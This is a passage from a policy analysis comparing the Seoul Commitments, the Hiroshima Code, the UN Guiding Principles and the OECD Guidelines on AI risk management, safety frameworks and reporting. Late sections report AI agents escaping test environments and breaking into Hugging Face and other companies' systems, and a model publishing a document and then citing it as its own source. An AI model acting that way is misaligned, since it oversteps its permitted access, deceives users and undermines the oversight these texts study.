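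In the third case, a developer buys images for detecting skin cancer from a supplier whose workers suffer psychologically from labelling graphic pictures. The developer is directly linked to that harm, and may come to contribute to it if it keeps buying the images and does nothing.

The surveillance example matters most for companies that sell general-purpose models, because it means a developer can be expected to help remedy harm that its customer inflicted. The OECD limits this expectation to cases where the developer's contribution was substantial, and it lets a company linked to thousands of customers address the most significant risks first. The Seoul Commitments ask companies to assess foreseeable misuse, but not to help the people it harms.

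The guidance also covers the severe risks that most concern frontier developers. The OECD's examples of high-risk uses include those that pose chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. It suggests that developers secure model weights, the files that hold a trained model, and consider training a smaller model if they aren't confident of making the planned one safe. When significant harm is imminent or severe harm is occurring, it says developers should stop developing and deploying the system until they can manage the risks. The older standards therefore cover more than discrimination, privacy and labour conditions. However, the OECD offers most of this as practical examples and says that not every example will suit every situation.

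### The matching tables

The OECD begins each of its six steps with a table that matches the step to the Hiroshima Code and other AI frameworks. None of these tables includes the Seoul Commitments, though the Commitments' paragraphs are easy to match with the steps. The last column below adds those matches; the other figures come from the OECD's tables.

| OECD step | Rows in the OECD's table | Hiroshima actions listed | Closest Seoul paragraphs |
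|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Policies and management | 18 | 4, 5, 7 | VI |
| 2. Identify and assess | 18 | 1, 2, 6, 7 | I, II |
| 3. Stop, prevent, reduce | 17 | 1, 2, 6, 7, 11 | III, IV |
| 4. Track | 15 | 4, in a row with no name | V |
| 5. Communicate | 17 | 4, 5 | VII, VIII |
| 6. Remedy | 7 | None | None |

The row without a name in Step 4 reads only "Principles 4" in both the OECD's web version and its PDF. It comes between an EU directive and a technical standard, as the Hiroshima Code does in four of the other tables, so the OECD almost certainly meant the Code and dropped the name in editing.

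The remedy table has only seven rows, while each of the others has at least fifteen. It omits the Hiroshima Code, the EU's AI Act and the risk management framework of the US standards agency NIST, but the tables are too rough to prove that none of these frameworks provides for remedy. Article 85 of the AI Act, for example, gives people a right to complain to a market surveillance authority. The table also omits the Council of Europe's method for assessing AI risks, even though the OECD lists that method's section on access to remedies under Step 3. The OECD says that the tables are not an "equivalency framework".

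The Hiroshima entries are rough too. Four of the eleven actions appear in no table, including the most obvious match for Step 5, the third action, under which developers publish a report on every significant new release. Yet under Step 5 the OECD advises companies, in almost the same words as the third action, to publish their systems' capabilities, limitations and domains of appropriate and inappropriate use, so it drew on the Code more than its tables show.

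The text of the Code confirms the table on remedy. The closest its eleven actions come to remedy is to encourage channels through which outsiders can report problems and vulnerabilities, but a company can fix a vulnerability without doing anything for the people it harmed.

The OECD doesn't explain why it left out the Seoul Commitments. It included a Canadian voluntary code for generative AI in five of the six tables, so the Commitments' voluntary status can't be the reason. The tables also include South Korea's AI Basic Act and UK guidance on testing and verifying AI systems, so both governments that hosted the Seoul summit are represented. Perhaps the OECD saw the Commitments as the companies' own promises and not as a framework for managing risk. As a result of the omission, a Seoul signatory can't look up in the tables which parts of due diligence its safety framework already covers.

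The Code also gets better treatment outside the tables. The OECD advises companies that buy from AI developers to ask which standards the developers have committed to follow, and gives the Hiroshima Code as an example. A hospital that follows this advice would use the older standards to check whether a supplier has accepted a newer one. The Seoul Commitments would be just as useful here, and probably more so, since anyone can look up who signed them.

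### Critics of the guidance

The harshest criticism of the guidance is aimed at what the OECD calls its "risk-agnostic" approach, which sets out a process without dealing with particular harms in detail. OECD Watch considers the failure to identify the many human and environmental risks of AI a serious gap. *Analysis of the OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* (Petterson, 2026) reports that the Trade Union Advisory Committee, which represents unions at the OECD, made a similar complaint on the day the guidance was published. The committee wanted recommendations on specific risks, such as violations of labour rights, and mention of both the International Labour Organization's declaration on fundamental rights at work and the role of collective bargaining in regulating AI.

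The OECD does not seem to have replied to either body directly. Its closest response is in the guidance, where it says it avoided focusing on particular risks so that the text would "remain evergreen" as understanding develops. That is a fair reason for not listing the risks of future models, but it does not answer the unions well, because the declaration they wanted dates from 1998 and the labour problems of data workers are well known. Some scattered material in the guidance is also more specific than the criticism suggests, including a list of high-risk uses and the example of workers who label images.

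The OECD's more practical response is an online tool with use cases for particular risks. Australia's National Contact Point gave mid-2026 as the launch date in its notice *OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*. OECD Watch welcomed the tool and said it would press the OECD to cover the leading risks and types of company.

OECD Watch also objected that the guidance doesn't address governments as users of AI, or as possible misusers in repressive regimes. The OECD Guidelines are recommendations to companies, so they cover a company that sells an AI system to a police force but not the police force that misuses it. The OECD does tell sellers to avoid contributing to the repression of peaceful protest, and to consider staying out of places where human rights can't be respected. The Guiding Principles cover both sides of such a sale, because they address states as well as companies.

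The OECD says in its introduction that existing frameworks address stakeholder engagement and remediation "less comprehensively", so the complaint that it only hinted at the gaps in other AI standards is partly unfair. But it doesn't name the frameworks that fall short. Readers have to compare the tables to find that the Hiroshima Code no longer appears at the last step, and the tables alone don't show whether the Code lacks remedy provisions or the OECD overlooked them.

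Despite their complaints, neither body rejected the guidance. Petterson, a research associate at a business and human rights centre in Lisbon, argues companies should use it anyway, because it is the only government-backed framework that covers the whole chain from suppliers to users. OECD Watch recommends that campaigners cite it in complaints about harm from AI. The OECD says the guidance can inform the decisions of National Contact Points when somebody alleges that a company has violated the Guidelines.

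## How precisely each text says what a company must do

Defenders of the AI pledges and critics of Ruggie's draft of the UN Guiding Principles were both partly right about precision. The Seoul Commitments contain the most definite promise of the four documents, but each company sets its own risk thresholds and judges whether its models have reached them. The UN Guiding Principles and the OECD Guidelines have no thresholds, but they explain how a company's responsibility depends on its part in a harm, which neither AI pledge does.

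### The Seoul Commitments

Paragraph II is the most important. It requires a signatory to set thresholds, explain how it chose them, give specific examples of situations in which a model would cross them, and monitor how close its models are. The definitions at the end of AGORA's copy add that "it should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached". They do not specify who should be able to assess this, and if only the company can, the sentence adds little.

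The Commitments do not define "severe" or list the risks that need a threshold. A company could set one for cyberattacks, leave out biological weapons and still claim to have followed paragraph II. It may also choose what kind of threshold to set. An outsider with access to the model can fairly easily test a threshold based on what the model can do. A threshold based on an estimate of risk is much harder to test, because the outsider would have to redo the estimate.

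Paragraph IV contains the stopping rule. Each signatory sets out in advance what it will do if a model's risk reaches a threshold, and continues developing or deploying the model only if it assesses that the remaining risk would stay below that threshold. "In the extreme", it promises not to develop or deploy the model at all. None of the other three documents has a stopping rule this definite. However, each signatory chooses its own threshold, measures the risk and decides whether its safeguards are good enough.

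The other paragraphs are looser:

- **Paragraph I** requires a risk assessment before deployment, but before and during training only "as appropriate". This fits badly with the promise not to develop a dangerous model, because a company that first looks at the risks after training has already developed it.
- **Paragraph III** asks the company to explain how it will choose and apply safeguards, including security for unreleased model weights.
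- **Paragraph V** asks it to keep investing in its ability to do all this.
- **Paragraph VI** asks for clear roles and "sufficient resources", with no indication of what would be sufficient.
- **Paragraph VII** requires publication, with exceptions for information that would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the public benefit. The company does the weighing.
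- **Paragraph VIII** asks it to explain what part outsiders play, if any.

The introduction to the Commitments qualifies all eight paragraphs with the clause that lets companies' approaches "evolve" if they publish their reasons. The clause may be meant to let companies improve their thresholds as tests get better, but read literally it also covers paragraph IV, so a company could drop its promise to stop if it publicly explained why. Only the three general outcomes (effective risk management, accountability and appropriate transparency) stay fixed, and they are the vaguest part of the text.

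The Commitments are also the only one of the four documents that sets a deadline. Anyone can check whether a company published its framework by the French summit in February 2025.

### The Hiroshima Code

The G7 governments ask developers to take eleven actions:

1. Identify, evaluate and reduce risks throughout a system's development and deployment.
2. After deployment, find and deal with vulnerabilities and, where appropriate, incidents and misuse.
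3. Publish what each system can and can't do, and what it should and shouldn't be used for.
4. Share information and report incidents to other developers, governments, civil society and academia.
5. Write, apply and disclose policies on governance and risk management.
6. Invest in physical security, cybersecurity and protection against insiders.
7. Develop ways for users to recognise AI-generated content, where technically feasible.
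8. Give priority to research on reducing risks.
9. Give priority to AI that helps with the world's greatest challenges, such as climate and health.
10. Help develop international technical standards and, where appropriate, adopt them.
11. Protect personal data and intellectual property, and manage the quality of training data.

The first action lists risks, which the Seoul Commitments do not. The list starts with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, dangers to health and safety, and models that copy themselves or train other models. It also includes bias, discrimination, breaches of privacy, threats to democratic values and human rights, and chain reactions that could affect a whole city or community. A developer that followed the list would look at many everyday harms that a Seoul signatory could ignore.

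Organisations commit only "to devote attention to the following risks as appropriate", so the list has less force than its length suggests. The Code gives much more detail on what to look for than on what to do after finding it. Action 1 calls for "appropriate mitigation" but sets no level of risk at which a developer should stop. The preamble comes closest to a stopping rule. It says organisations should not develop or deploy systems in ways that facilitate terrorism or pose "substantial risks" to safety, security and human rights, but the governments did not define "substantial".

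Qualifiers such as "as appropriate" and "where appropriate" occur sixteen times in the eleven actions. The Seoul text, which is less than half as long, has four in its eight paragraphs. Some flexibility is reasonable because universities and charities may endorse the code alongside the largest companies, and the same duties could not fit them all. But the qualifiers also apply to disclosures that a developer has a reason to avoid, such as telling the authorities about a dangerous capability.

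Two of the Code's actions are precise enough for an outsider to check. Under action 3, the report on each significant new release should include details of the developer's safety tests and the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make the system misbehave. Under action 7, the data attached to AI-generated content should identify the service or model that produced it, but need not identify the user. The Code is less exact about withholding a dangerous model.

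### The Guiding Principles

The UN Guiding Principles make a company's responsibility depend on whether it causes, contributes to or is directly linked to the harm, rather than listing dangers or setting limits. Under Principle 13, which draws this distinction, a company's activities include what it fails to do, so a developer can contribute to harm by leaving out an obvious safeguard.

Principle 14 allows a small company simpler methods only if the harm it could do is not severe. Under the official commentary, which the non-profit Shift reproduces in *Pillar 2*, severity depends on scale (gravity), scope (the number of people affected) and "irremediable character". Allison-Hope and colleagues would apply the same criteria to AI. A start-up with thirty employees therefore can't use its size as an excuse if its model could help somebody make a weapon.

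Principles 17 to 21 describe due diligence:

- **Principle 17** sets the scope. Due diligence should begin as early as possible in a new activity and continue for as long as the activity does.
- **Principle 18** covers assessment. The company should draw on expert advice and consult the people it may harm, and the commentary recommends a fresh assessment before major decisions such as a product launch.
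- **Principle 19** covers action. A company that causes harm should stop or prevent it. One that contributes should end its contribution and use its influence over others to reduce what remains. One that is only linked to the harm should use its influence, and consider ending the relationship if that fails.
- **Principle 20** covers tracking, with suitable indicators and feedback from the people affected.
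- **Principle 21** covers communication. A company whose work carries a risk of severe harm should report formally, in enough detail for outsiders to judge whether its response to a particular harm was adequate.

Principle 22, on remedy, completes the sequence.

The Guiding Principles are stricter than the Seoul commitments in that they set no level of harm to human rights that a company may tolerate, whereas a Seoul signatory may accept any risk below its own threshold. This also makes the Principles hard to apply to a product with hundreds of millions of users, some of whom will certainly misuse it. A developer can't reduce that risk to zero without withdrawing the product, and the Principles give no measure of how much is too much. They use words such as "appropriate" and "necessary" instead, which critics complained about at the time.

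### The OECD Guidelines

The general policies and human rights chapter of the OECD Guidelines take largely the same approach as the UN Guiding Principles, and the official commentary settles some questions that the Principles leave open. Under the commentary, a company can contribute to harm by making it easier for someone else to cause it or by giving them a reason to, but minor or trivial contributions do not count. Companies should also consider both the intended use and the reasonably foreseeable misuse of their products.

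The two older standards differ on which harms a company should address first. The Guiding Principles prioritize harms that are most severe or that delay would make irreversible, while the OECD Guidelines rank harms by severity and likelihood together. The difference hardly matters for a clothing company checking its suppliers, but it could matter a great deal for an AI developer weighing a very unlikely catastrophe.

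Governments added the OECD Guidelines' most relevant provisions for AI in 2023. Under the technology chapter in OECD (2023), a company should carry out due diligence on any harm connected with technology, attach appropriate safeguards when it licenses technology to others, and follow accepted rules on handling data, including rules against manipulating consumers. None of the chapter's seven recommendations mentions AI, and the main one only refers companies to the Guidelines' general policies.

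The same governments wrote more exact rules in other chapters. The bribery chapter says a company should not engage in any act of corruption. The environment chapter calls for measurable targets based on science and regular checks on progress. Under its precautionary rule, a company should not use scientific uncertainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage to the environment. The technology chapter has neither measurable targets nor a precautionary rule. The practical examples in the OECD's 2026 AI guidance only partly make up for this.

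### The four texts compared

| | What the company does | What triggers it | Deadline | How an outsider could show a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul Commitments | Publishes a framework with thresholds; stops if it can't keep risk below them | A severe risk reaches the company's own threshold | February 2025 for the framework; none for stopping | No framework, or continued work on a model that the company's own published results put above the threshold |
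| Hiroshima Code | Tests for risks and reduces them; reports on releases | Work on an advanced system; each significant release | Testing before deployment; no date for reports | No report on a significant release |
| Guiding Principles | Carries out due diligence; prevents or ends its part in harm | Actual or potential harm to human rights | As early as possible in a new activity, then continuously | No public human rights policy, or harm that the company should have foreseen and did not act on |
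| OECD Guidelines | Does the same for a wider range of harm, including from technology | Actual or potential harm to people, the environment or society | No date; effort in proportion to severity and likelihood | As for the Guiding Principles, with a National Contact Point to consider the claim |

Under all four texts, the breaches that are easy to show concern paperwork. Evidence of the most important failures, such as ignoring a threshold or overlooking a foreseeable danger, usually stays inside the company. The older standards have a partial advantage because harm itself is visible. If a system wrongly cuts off someone's welfare payments, that person can describe what happened without seeing the developer's test results. For catastrophic risks, an outsider would want to show the breach before any harm occurs, and only the Seoul Commitments set a line that a company might visibly cross.

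### A model near its biological-weapons threshold

An invented case shows how the four texts work in practice. A developer called Larch has published a safety framework with a threshold for biological weapons. A model crosses it by giving "meaningful help" to someone with ordinary scientific training who wants to make such a weapon, and Larch will then treat the model as too dangerous to release without stronger safeguards. Three weeks before a launch, Larch's testers find that the new model scores high on most of the tests they chose as warning signs. Outside biologists disagree about whether the model's help is meaningful. Larch can launch on schedule, launch late with stronger safeguards, or shelve the model.

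**Seoul Commitments.** Larch has to assess the model before launch, taking account of foreseeable misuse and how well its safeguards work, and compare the result with its threshold. Paragraph IV applies to risks that "meet or exceed" the threshold, and this model's risk may only be close to it. If the managers believe the more relaxed biologists, they can launch on schedule and keep their promise, but if they believe the worried ones, they can launch only after concluding that stronger safeguards bring the risk back below the threshold, and must otherwise stop. The Commitments contain no rule for deciding whom to believe when the evidence is mixed. The examples that Larch had to publish with its threshold could help, but only if one resembles this case.

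**Hiroshima Code.** Biological weapons are in the first entry on the Code's list of risks, so Larch should test for them in a secure environment, at several points in development, using its own staff and independent testers. The Code has no threshold, so it makes no difference whether the model is just above or just below one. Larch should reduce any such risk it finds, publish details of the tests, protect the model's weights and watch for misuse after launch. It should also share what it knows about the dangerous capability with other developers and the authorities, "as appropriate". Larch decides which safeguards are enough and whether the remaining risk is "substantial".

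**Guiding Principles.** If someone used the model in an attack, the attacker would cause the harm, but Larch would probably have contributed to it by making it easier. Mass deaths would rank highest on scale, scope and irremediability, so Larch should address this risk first. It should have started due diligence when it planned the model, not three weeks before launch. It can't consult everyone who might die in an attack, but the commentary suggests turning to independent experts in such cases. Above all, Larch should take the steps necessary to prevent its contribution. For a model just short of its threshold, this supports delay more clearly than the Seoul Commitments do. The Guiding Principles don't specify how strong the evidence has to be or which safeguards would be enough.

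The result is similar under the OECD Guidelines, with a few complications. An individual customer does not usually count as a business relationship, but the OECD notes that a company can still contribute to harm that customers cause. Larch might reply that its contribution would be minor because the model only repeats what textbooks contain. It might also point out that an attack is unlikely, since likelihood counts in the OECD's ranking of risks. Its position would be weaker if it planned to let people download the model's weights. For products that a company can no longer influence after sale, the OECD stresses prevention before and at the point of sale, and a developer can't recall weights that thousands of people have copied.

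The *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all put stronger protections on new models because their tests could not rule out that the models might help somebody make biological weapons. The companies reported tighter security, limits on deployment and real-time monitoring.

The companies treated doubt as a reason to act, although none of the four documents clearly says that a developer should. The closest provision is the precautionary rule in the OECD's environment chapter, which was written for pollution and similar damage. The companies' decisions are good evidence for defenders of the pledges, who argue that preparing in advance changes what companies do. But this evidence comes from the companies' own accounts, and a developer that decided not to act on the same doubt would not obviously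 have broken the Seoul Commitments.

### What companies put in their frameworks

In practice, the precision of the Seoul promise depends on the frameworks that companies use to fulfil it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had frameworks before the summit. METR has released several editions of its comparison of the published frameworks, including one in December 2025.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists nine features that the frameworks tend to share. Developers intend to test for a model's full capabilities during training as well as before and after deployment, to set up internal and external oversight, and to update their frameworks from time to time. Many companies have therefore gone further than paragraph I on testing during training. But METR does not grade how firm these intentions are, and it notes substantial differences between the frameworks.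 Nvidia and Cohere, for example, concentrate on risks in particular fields of use as well as catastrophes, while xAI and Magic relied heavily on numerical benchmarks.

In December 2025, the research non-profit SaferAI published *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), which scores the twelve frameworks that Seoul signatories had published against 65 weighted criteria. The criteria are adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and grouped into four equally weighted dimensions. Each company received between 0% and 100% on each criterion, with lower marks for wording such as "we may consider". One researcher made the first assessment in three of the dimensions and another in the fourth, and two more reviewed all the scores.

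The median company scored 18%. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%, and Cohere scored lowest at 8%. A company that adopted the best practice any of the twelve had published on each criterion would have scored 54%.

| Dimension | What it covers | Median | Best practices combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | Finding known and unknown risks | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | Deciding how much risk is acceptable and setting thresholds | 17% | 39% |
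| Risk treatment | Safeguards, and monitoring whether they work | 21% | 54% |
| Risk governance | Who decides, who advises and who can object | 20% | 75% |
| **Overall** | | **18%** | **54%** |

The results on thresholds are the most relevant to the Seoul Commitments. Eight of the twelve companies scored 10% or less on numerical thresholds, and most used phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without saying what would count as meaningful. The numbers that companies did give differed widely. xAI's figure for misuse was more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage. OpenAI defined severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Both are compatible with paragraph II of the Commitments, which lets each company decide what is intolerable.

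Few companies made a firm promise to stop. Four scored 50% on this criterion and the other eight scored 25% or less. OpenAI promised to halt further development if a model reached its highest level of capability without adequate safeguards. Meta also promised to stop, but only for models that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so the promise could lapse if a rival had an equally dangerous model. xAI said that it "may" temporarily shut a system down. Oddly, this hedged wording received the same 50% as OpenAI's promise, and small differences between scores deserve little weight.

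xAI also shows what a numerical threshold is good for. Stelling and colleagues note that its draft framework contained specific thresholds, and that Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded the ones for cyberattacks. The final version of the framework, published in August, left them out. Outsiders could notice this only because the draft had contained numbers.

The final version also replaced "would" with "may" in several places and dropped a commitment to have outsiders test the company's safeguards. Google DeepMind made similar changes. For one threshold, its earlier framework gave the example of AI research going twice as fast as in 2020–2024, but the new version referred only to "historical rates". The study found no clear justification for either company's changes, although the Seoul Commitments let a company change its approach only if it publishes its reasons.

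When Anthropic released the third version of its framework in February 2026, it removed its commitment to pause unilaterally and published its reasons at length. It thereby met the condition for changing its approach, but gave up the kind of promise that paragraph IV contains. The text of the Commitments supports both a reading of the "evolve" clause that allows this and one that does not.

The February rewrite also makes part of the study out of date. Its scores for Anthropic are based on version 2.2, from May 2025, but METR's *Published company policies* already lists version 3.1. Anthropic was one of the four companies that scored 50% for their promises to stop, and it would probably score lower on that criterion now.

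### Low scores in a young field

An obvious objection to SaferAI is that a three-year-old practice shouldn't be expected to match nuclear power. Stelling and colleagues largely accept this, calling their criteria an aspirational benchmark and conceding that low scores may be natural in a field without decades of experience. They also scored only AI developers, so it is hard to know how bad 18% is without a bank or an airline scored on the same criteria.

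A company could keep all its Seoul Commitments and still score poorly, because SaferAI looks for measures such as a senior risk officer, internal audits and a risk committee, while paragraph VI requires only clear roles and enough resources. The study is therefore better evidence of how little the Commitments require than of how well companies have kept them.

The reply works best for risk analysis, where even the best practices combined reach only 39%. That suggests nobody yet knows how to say in measurable terms how much risk from a model is acceptable. It is unfair to blame one company for failing to solve a problem the whole industry has not solved.

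It works much less well for governance, where combining the companies' best practices would give a score of 75%, but the median score is 20%. Banks have commonly had risk committees, risk officers and internal auditors for decades, and companies can appoint them without any scientific advance. Yet seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit, and eight scored zero on senior risk officers. Only G42, the developer from the United Arab Emirates, described a full management committee for AI risk.

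The 54% figure still needs some caution. It combines the highest-scoring written promises of twelve companies, and a practice that suits one may not suit another. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the highest score went to a company outside the five that the study treats as leading the field, and such companies may promise more because they face less pressure to deliver. SaferAI also helped write G42's framework, which came third overall. The researchers marked only what companies had written, so a company's score could be much better or worse than its practices deserve.

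## Who checks, and what they check

Someone would have to read a company's records and question its staff to learn whether it runs the tests described in its safety framework. None of the four documents provides for this.

Each document has a weaker kind of checking instead. Companies answer an OECD questionnaire about how they apply the Hiroshima Code. Under the Seoul Commitments, they publish their own reports, which outsiders can read. Governments that adhere to the OECD Guidelines review one another's complaints offices. The UN has a group of five experts for the Guiding Principles, who deal mainly with states.

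### The Hiroshima questionnaire

In their March 2024 Trento declaration, G7 ministers promised to develop ways of monitoring how organisations apply the Code. The OECD drafted a questionnaire with officials and outside experts, then tested it between 9 July and 6 September 2024. According to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process reporting* (2024), twenty organisations from ten countries took part, including developers of advanced systems, start-ups, universities and firms that sell AI auditing services.

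The OECD opened the finished framework on 7 February 2025. ITEdgeNews' *OECD launches global framework to monitor application of G7 Hiroshima AI Code* lists 13 companies that had already promised to report, six American and seven Japanese. All 13 reported that year, although Amazon's report did not appear until 31 October. The *Reporting Framework* page of Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications counts 19 responses by the end of April. Another followed in May and five more between October and December, bringing the first year's total to 25.

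The first version had 39 questions under seven headings, which together cover the Code's eleven actions:

1. Identifying and evaluating risks
2. Managing risks and securing information
3. Telling users what a system can and can't do
4. Governance and handling of incidents
5. Labelling AI-generated content
6. Research on safety
7. Benefits to people and the world

The OECD publishes every report in full, under the name of the organisation that wrote it. The OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* gives the rules that applied during a trial of the framework's second version. OECD staff check that the organisation is based in an eligible country, that it has answered every question and that its links work. They do not assess whether the answers are true. The organisation attests that its answers are accurate to the best of its knowledge.

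Organisations that commit to the Code and complete the questionnaire appear under the HAIP Brand, a label named after the Hiroshima AI Process. The OECD warns beside the list of reports that it is not endorsing the organisations' practices or certifying that they comply with the Code.

The only sanction in the pilot rules is removal from the Brand page, which the OECD may impose if an organisation's conduct turns out not to match its report or if it knowingly gave inaccurate information. Neither the Code nor the Seoul Commitments contains a similar sanction. But the pilot rules don't specify who would discover a mismatch, and the OECD's staff do not look for one.

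OpenAI's second report shows how little the staff's three checks can catch. It appeared on 2 October 2026, less than three months after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test. The checks would have given the same results whether or not the company had mentioned the break-in.

### What the first reports were worth

*How are AI developers managing risks?* (Perset and Fialho Esposito, 2025), by two OECD staff members, analyses the first twenty reports. The OECD's summary, *G7 AI transparency reporting*, gives the main findings. Developers of highly capable models had set capability thresholds that trigger extra safeguards, much as the Seoul Commitments require. Many organisations tested their systems by trying to make them misbehave. Larger companies were piloting watermarks and similar labels for AI-generated content, but few organisations had adopted them. Engagement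 with civil society was less developed than with governments and universities.

These findings come from organisations' own reports, so the analysis can show which practices organisations commonly claim to follow, but not how many actually follow them. Several participants also found that writing the report helped them internally, because technical, legal and executive staff had to agree on who was responsible for what. That benefit is plausible and does not depend on anyone checking the answers.

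The participants strongly opposed any ranking of the reports. They argued that ranking would penalise honesty and discourage organisations from taking part. This argument has some merit, since a company that admits a weakness would rank below one that hides it. But the same problem arises whenever a customer compares two suppliers' reports, which is one of the uses the OECD intends. Verification would reduce the problem, because a company could no longer gain much by hiding a weakness.

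*The HAIP Reporting Framework*, by Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026), is the fullest outside review. Most of them work or have worked at the Center for Democracy and Technology or the Brookings Institution, two research organisations in Washington. They read the 24 reports available by late November 2025, surveyed 110 people and interviewed people who had helped to design or use the framework.

The reports were hard to compare. They ran from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen described company-wide practices, ten described both company-wide practices and particular models, and one focused more on models. About a third relied heavily on links to other documents. Linked pages can change or disappear, which makes it hard to hold a company to what it claimed a year earlier.

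A more serious problem was that most answers were too general to verify. Most organisations did not clearly separate what they already did from what they planned to do. They described safety tests but rarely gave error rates or other results. Part of the fault lay with the OECD, because many of its questions asked whether an organisation did something, so "yes" was a complete answer. For example, organisations confirmed that they had privacy policies but gave little detail on how they kept personal information out of training data.

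Bogen and colleagues also noticed that some foundation model developers, who face the most public scrutiny, gave less detail than companies with fewer resources. Some wrote at length about their policies but were vague about how they worked in practice. Others gave short, uniform answers and pointed to their own documents. A reader who already knew those documents would have learned little from the reports.

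Their most useful recommendation for checking is that companies should disclose whether an outsider has audited any part of the report and, if so, who did it, when, and what they found. Readers could then see which answers someone outside the company had checked. The OECD would not have to inspect anyone, and the framework could stay voluntary.

### Version 2.0

The OECD launched a second version of its reporting framework on 28 May 2026, alongside a meeting of G7 digital ministers in Paris. The new version separated model developers, application developers and companies that only use AI, so that each answers the questions relevant to it. It also added questions on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, and simplified reporting, mainly for small and medium-sized firms. The OECD described this as extending the framework "beyond large model developers".

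More than 50 organisations had pledged to use the new version, and the OECD (2026) encouraged them to report by 1 September so that their reports could be included in its next analysis. By the end of November the OECD had published 35 reports for 2026, 31 of them on 2 October. That was ten more than in the whole of 2025. Ten of the 2026 reports came from France, which held the G7 presidency that year and had produced none the year before.

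The pledges have a poorer record. Of the 55 organisations named on the list in May, 20 had reported by the end of November. Nine of the 25 organisations that reported in 2025 had not reported again more than a year after their first report. Under the pilot rules, an organisation had to report at least every twelve months or risk removal from the Brand page. At the launch, the OECD only invited organisations to update their reports annually, so it is unclear whether a company like Amazon, which last reported in October 2025, has broken any rule.

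Among the twenty companies that signed the Seoul Commitments, nine have reported, pledged to report or come from the small group of best-known developers that did neither:

| Company | Reported in 2025 | Pledged in May 2026 | Reported in 2026, to 30 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | No | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Probably | Probably |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
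| Amazon | Yes | Yes | No |
| Cohere | No | Yes | Yes |
| Mistral AI | No | Yes | No |
| Meta | No | No | No |
| xAI | No | No | No |

The list of reports has an unnamed American entry for each year. The 2025 entry must be Google's, because the OECD (2025) named Google among the companies whose first reports it had analysed, so the 2026 entry probably is too. The list of pledges has a gap where Google would come alphabetically.

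The other eleven Seoul signatories, including IBM, Nvidia, Samsung and all the Chinese companies, appear in none of the three columns. Five signatories reported in 2025, and five reported in 2026 if Google was among them that year. The growth from 25 reports to 35 therefore came from non-signatories, including the Paris transport operator RATP and the advertising company Criteo. Their reports may help hospitals, shops and other users of AI learn from one another, but they add little to what is known about the most capable systems, which the G7 wrote the Code to address.

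The OECD has not yet published its full analysis of the new reports. It now plans to include any submitted by 15 January 2027, four and a half months after the original deadline. Its staff have published two shorter articles on the 31 reports submitted between June and September, with the usual disclaimer that the views are their own.

The OECD's *Inside AI risk management*, from 23 November, explains that several questions now combine tick boxes with space for a description. This answers part of the criticism from Bogen and colleagues, because a reader can count how many organisations claim a practice and then read each one's description of it.

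OECD's *Governing agentic AI* (1 December) gives a first example of such a count. Of the 31 organisations, 26 build or use AI agents. Twenty of these reported specific ways of identifying the risks agents create. Only eight, including a firm with fewer than ten employees, described looking beyond the model to the tools, data and other systems the agent can reach.

That is more informative than anything in the first round's published findings. But an organisation that didn't describe a practice may still have one, and a ticked box is no easier to verify than a written description. Version 2.0 has made the claims easier to compare but hasn't changed how they are checked.

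### Reading what Seoul signatories publish

The two governments that brokered the Seoul Commitments appointed nobody to monitor them. Paragraphs VII and VIII leave reporting to the companies. Under paragraph VIII, this includes reporting any role outsiders have in checking whether a company follows its own framework.

METR and SaferAI have voluntarily filled some of the gap. Their comparisons have been valuable, but they depend on donors and on what companies choose to publish on their websites. Neither group is entitled to answers from companies, and either could stop this work at any time.

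Ben Garfinkel hoped in 2024 that the public would be able to judge companies, but his institute, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), is less hopeful about the most serious incidents since then. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* reviews cases in which AI agents broke out of test environments and got into other companies' systems. The public learned of these cases from independent researchers, government evaluators, the companies whose systems the agents had entered, and the developers themselves. Some of the developers were already subject to reporting rules, but GovAI concluded that those rules do not reliably ensure that anyone reports such incidents or investigates them independently.

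The investigations that did follow were voluntary and limited. GovAI credits them with concrete lessons, including from the Hugging Face attack, but notes that they left important questions open. This is roughly what one would expect under the Seoul Commitments, where checks can be good but the company must agree to them and to what they cover.

OpenAI has since promised more. On 16 September 2026 it published six previously undisclosed cases of its models misbehaving and promised to report such cases systematically, according to The Standard's *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*. In one case from May, a model put a document on the internet and then cited it as a source for its own answer. The promise covers unauthorised actions, escapes from oversight and unplanned coordination between systems, whether or not they harm anyone.

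That goes well beyond both paragraph VII and the Hiroshima Code. The Code encourages developers to report incidents "as appropriate", while OpenAI has named the kinds of incident it will report. OpenAI still decides which events qualify, and outsiders can't count the ones it leaves out. Two of the six cases dated from May, about four months before the public learned of them.

Governments have started to discuss a way of learning about AI failures that depends less on developers. At a meeting of 22 countries and the European Commission on 28 October, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed a voluntary pilot in which countries would agree on categories of incident and exchange reports securely. CNA's *Interested parties, countries can come together to launch AI incident reporting pilot* reports that he modelled the pilot on aviation, where airlines and authorities study near misses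 as well as crashes. He pointed out that knowledge about the safety of frontier models comes mostly from developers, although the governments and businesses that use the models also see them fail.

User reports, which have so far only been proposed, would give checkers a second source to compare with a developer's own account. Neither the Hiroshima reporting framework nor the Seoul Commitments provides such a source.

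### The older standards: governments checking governments

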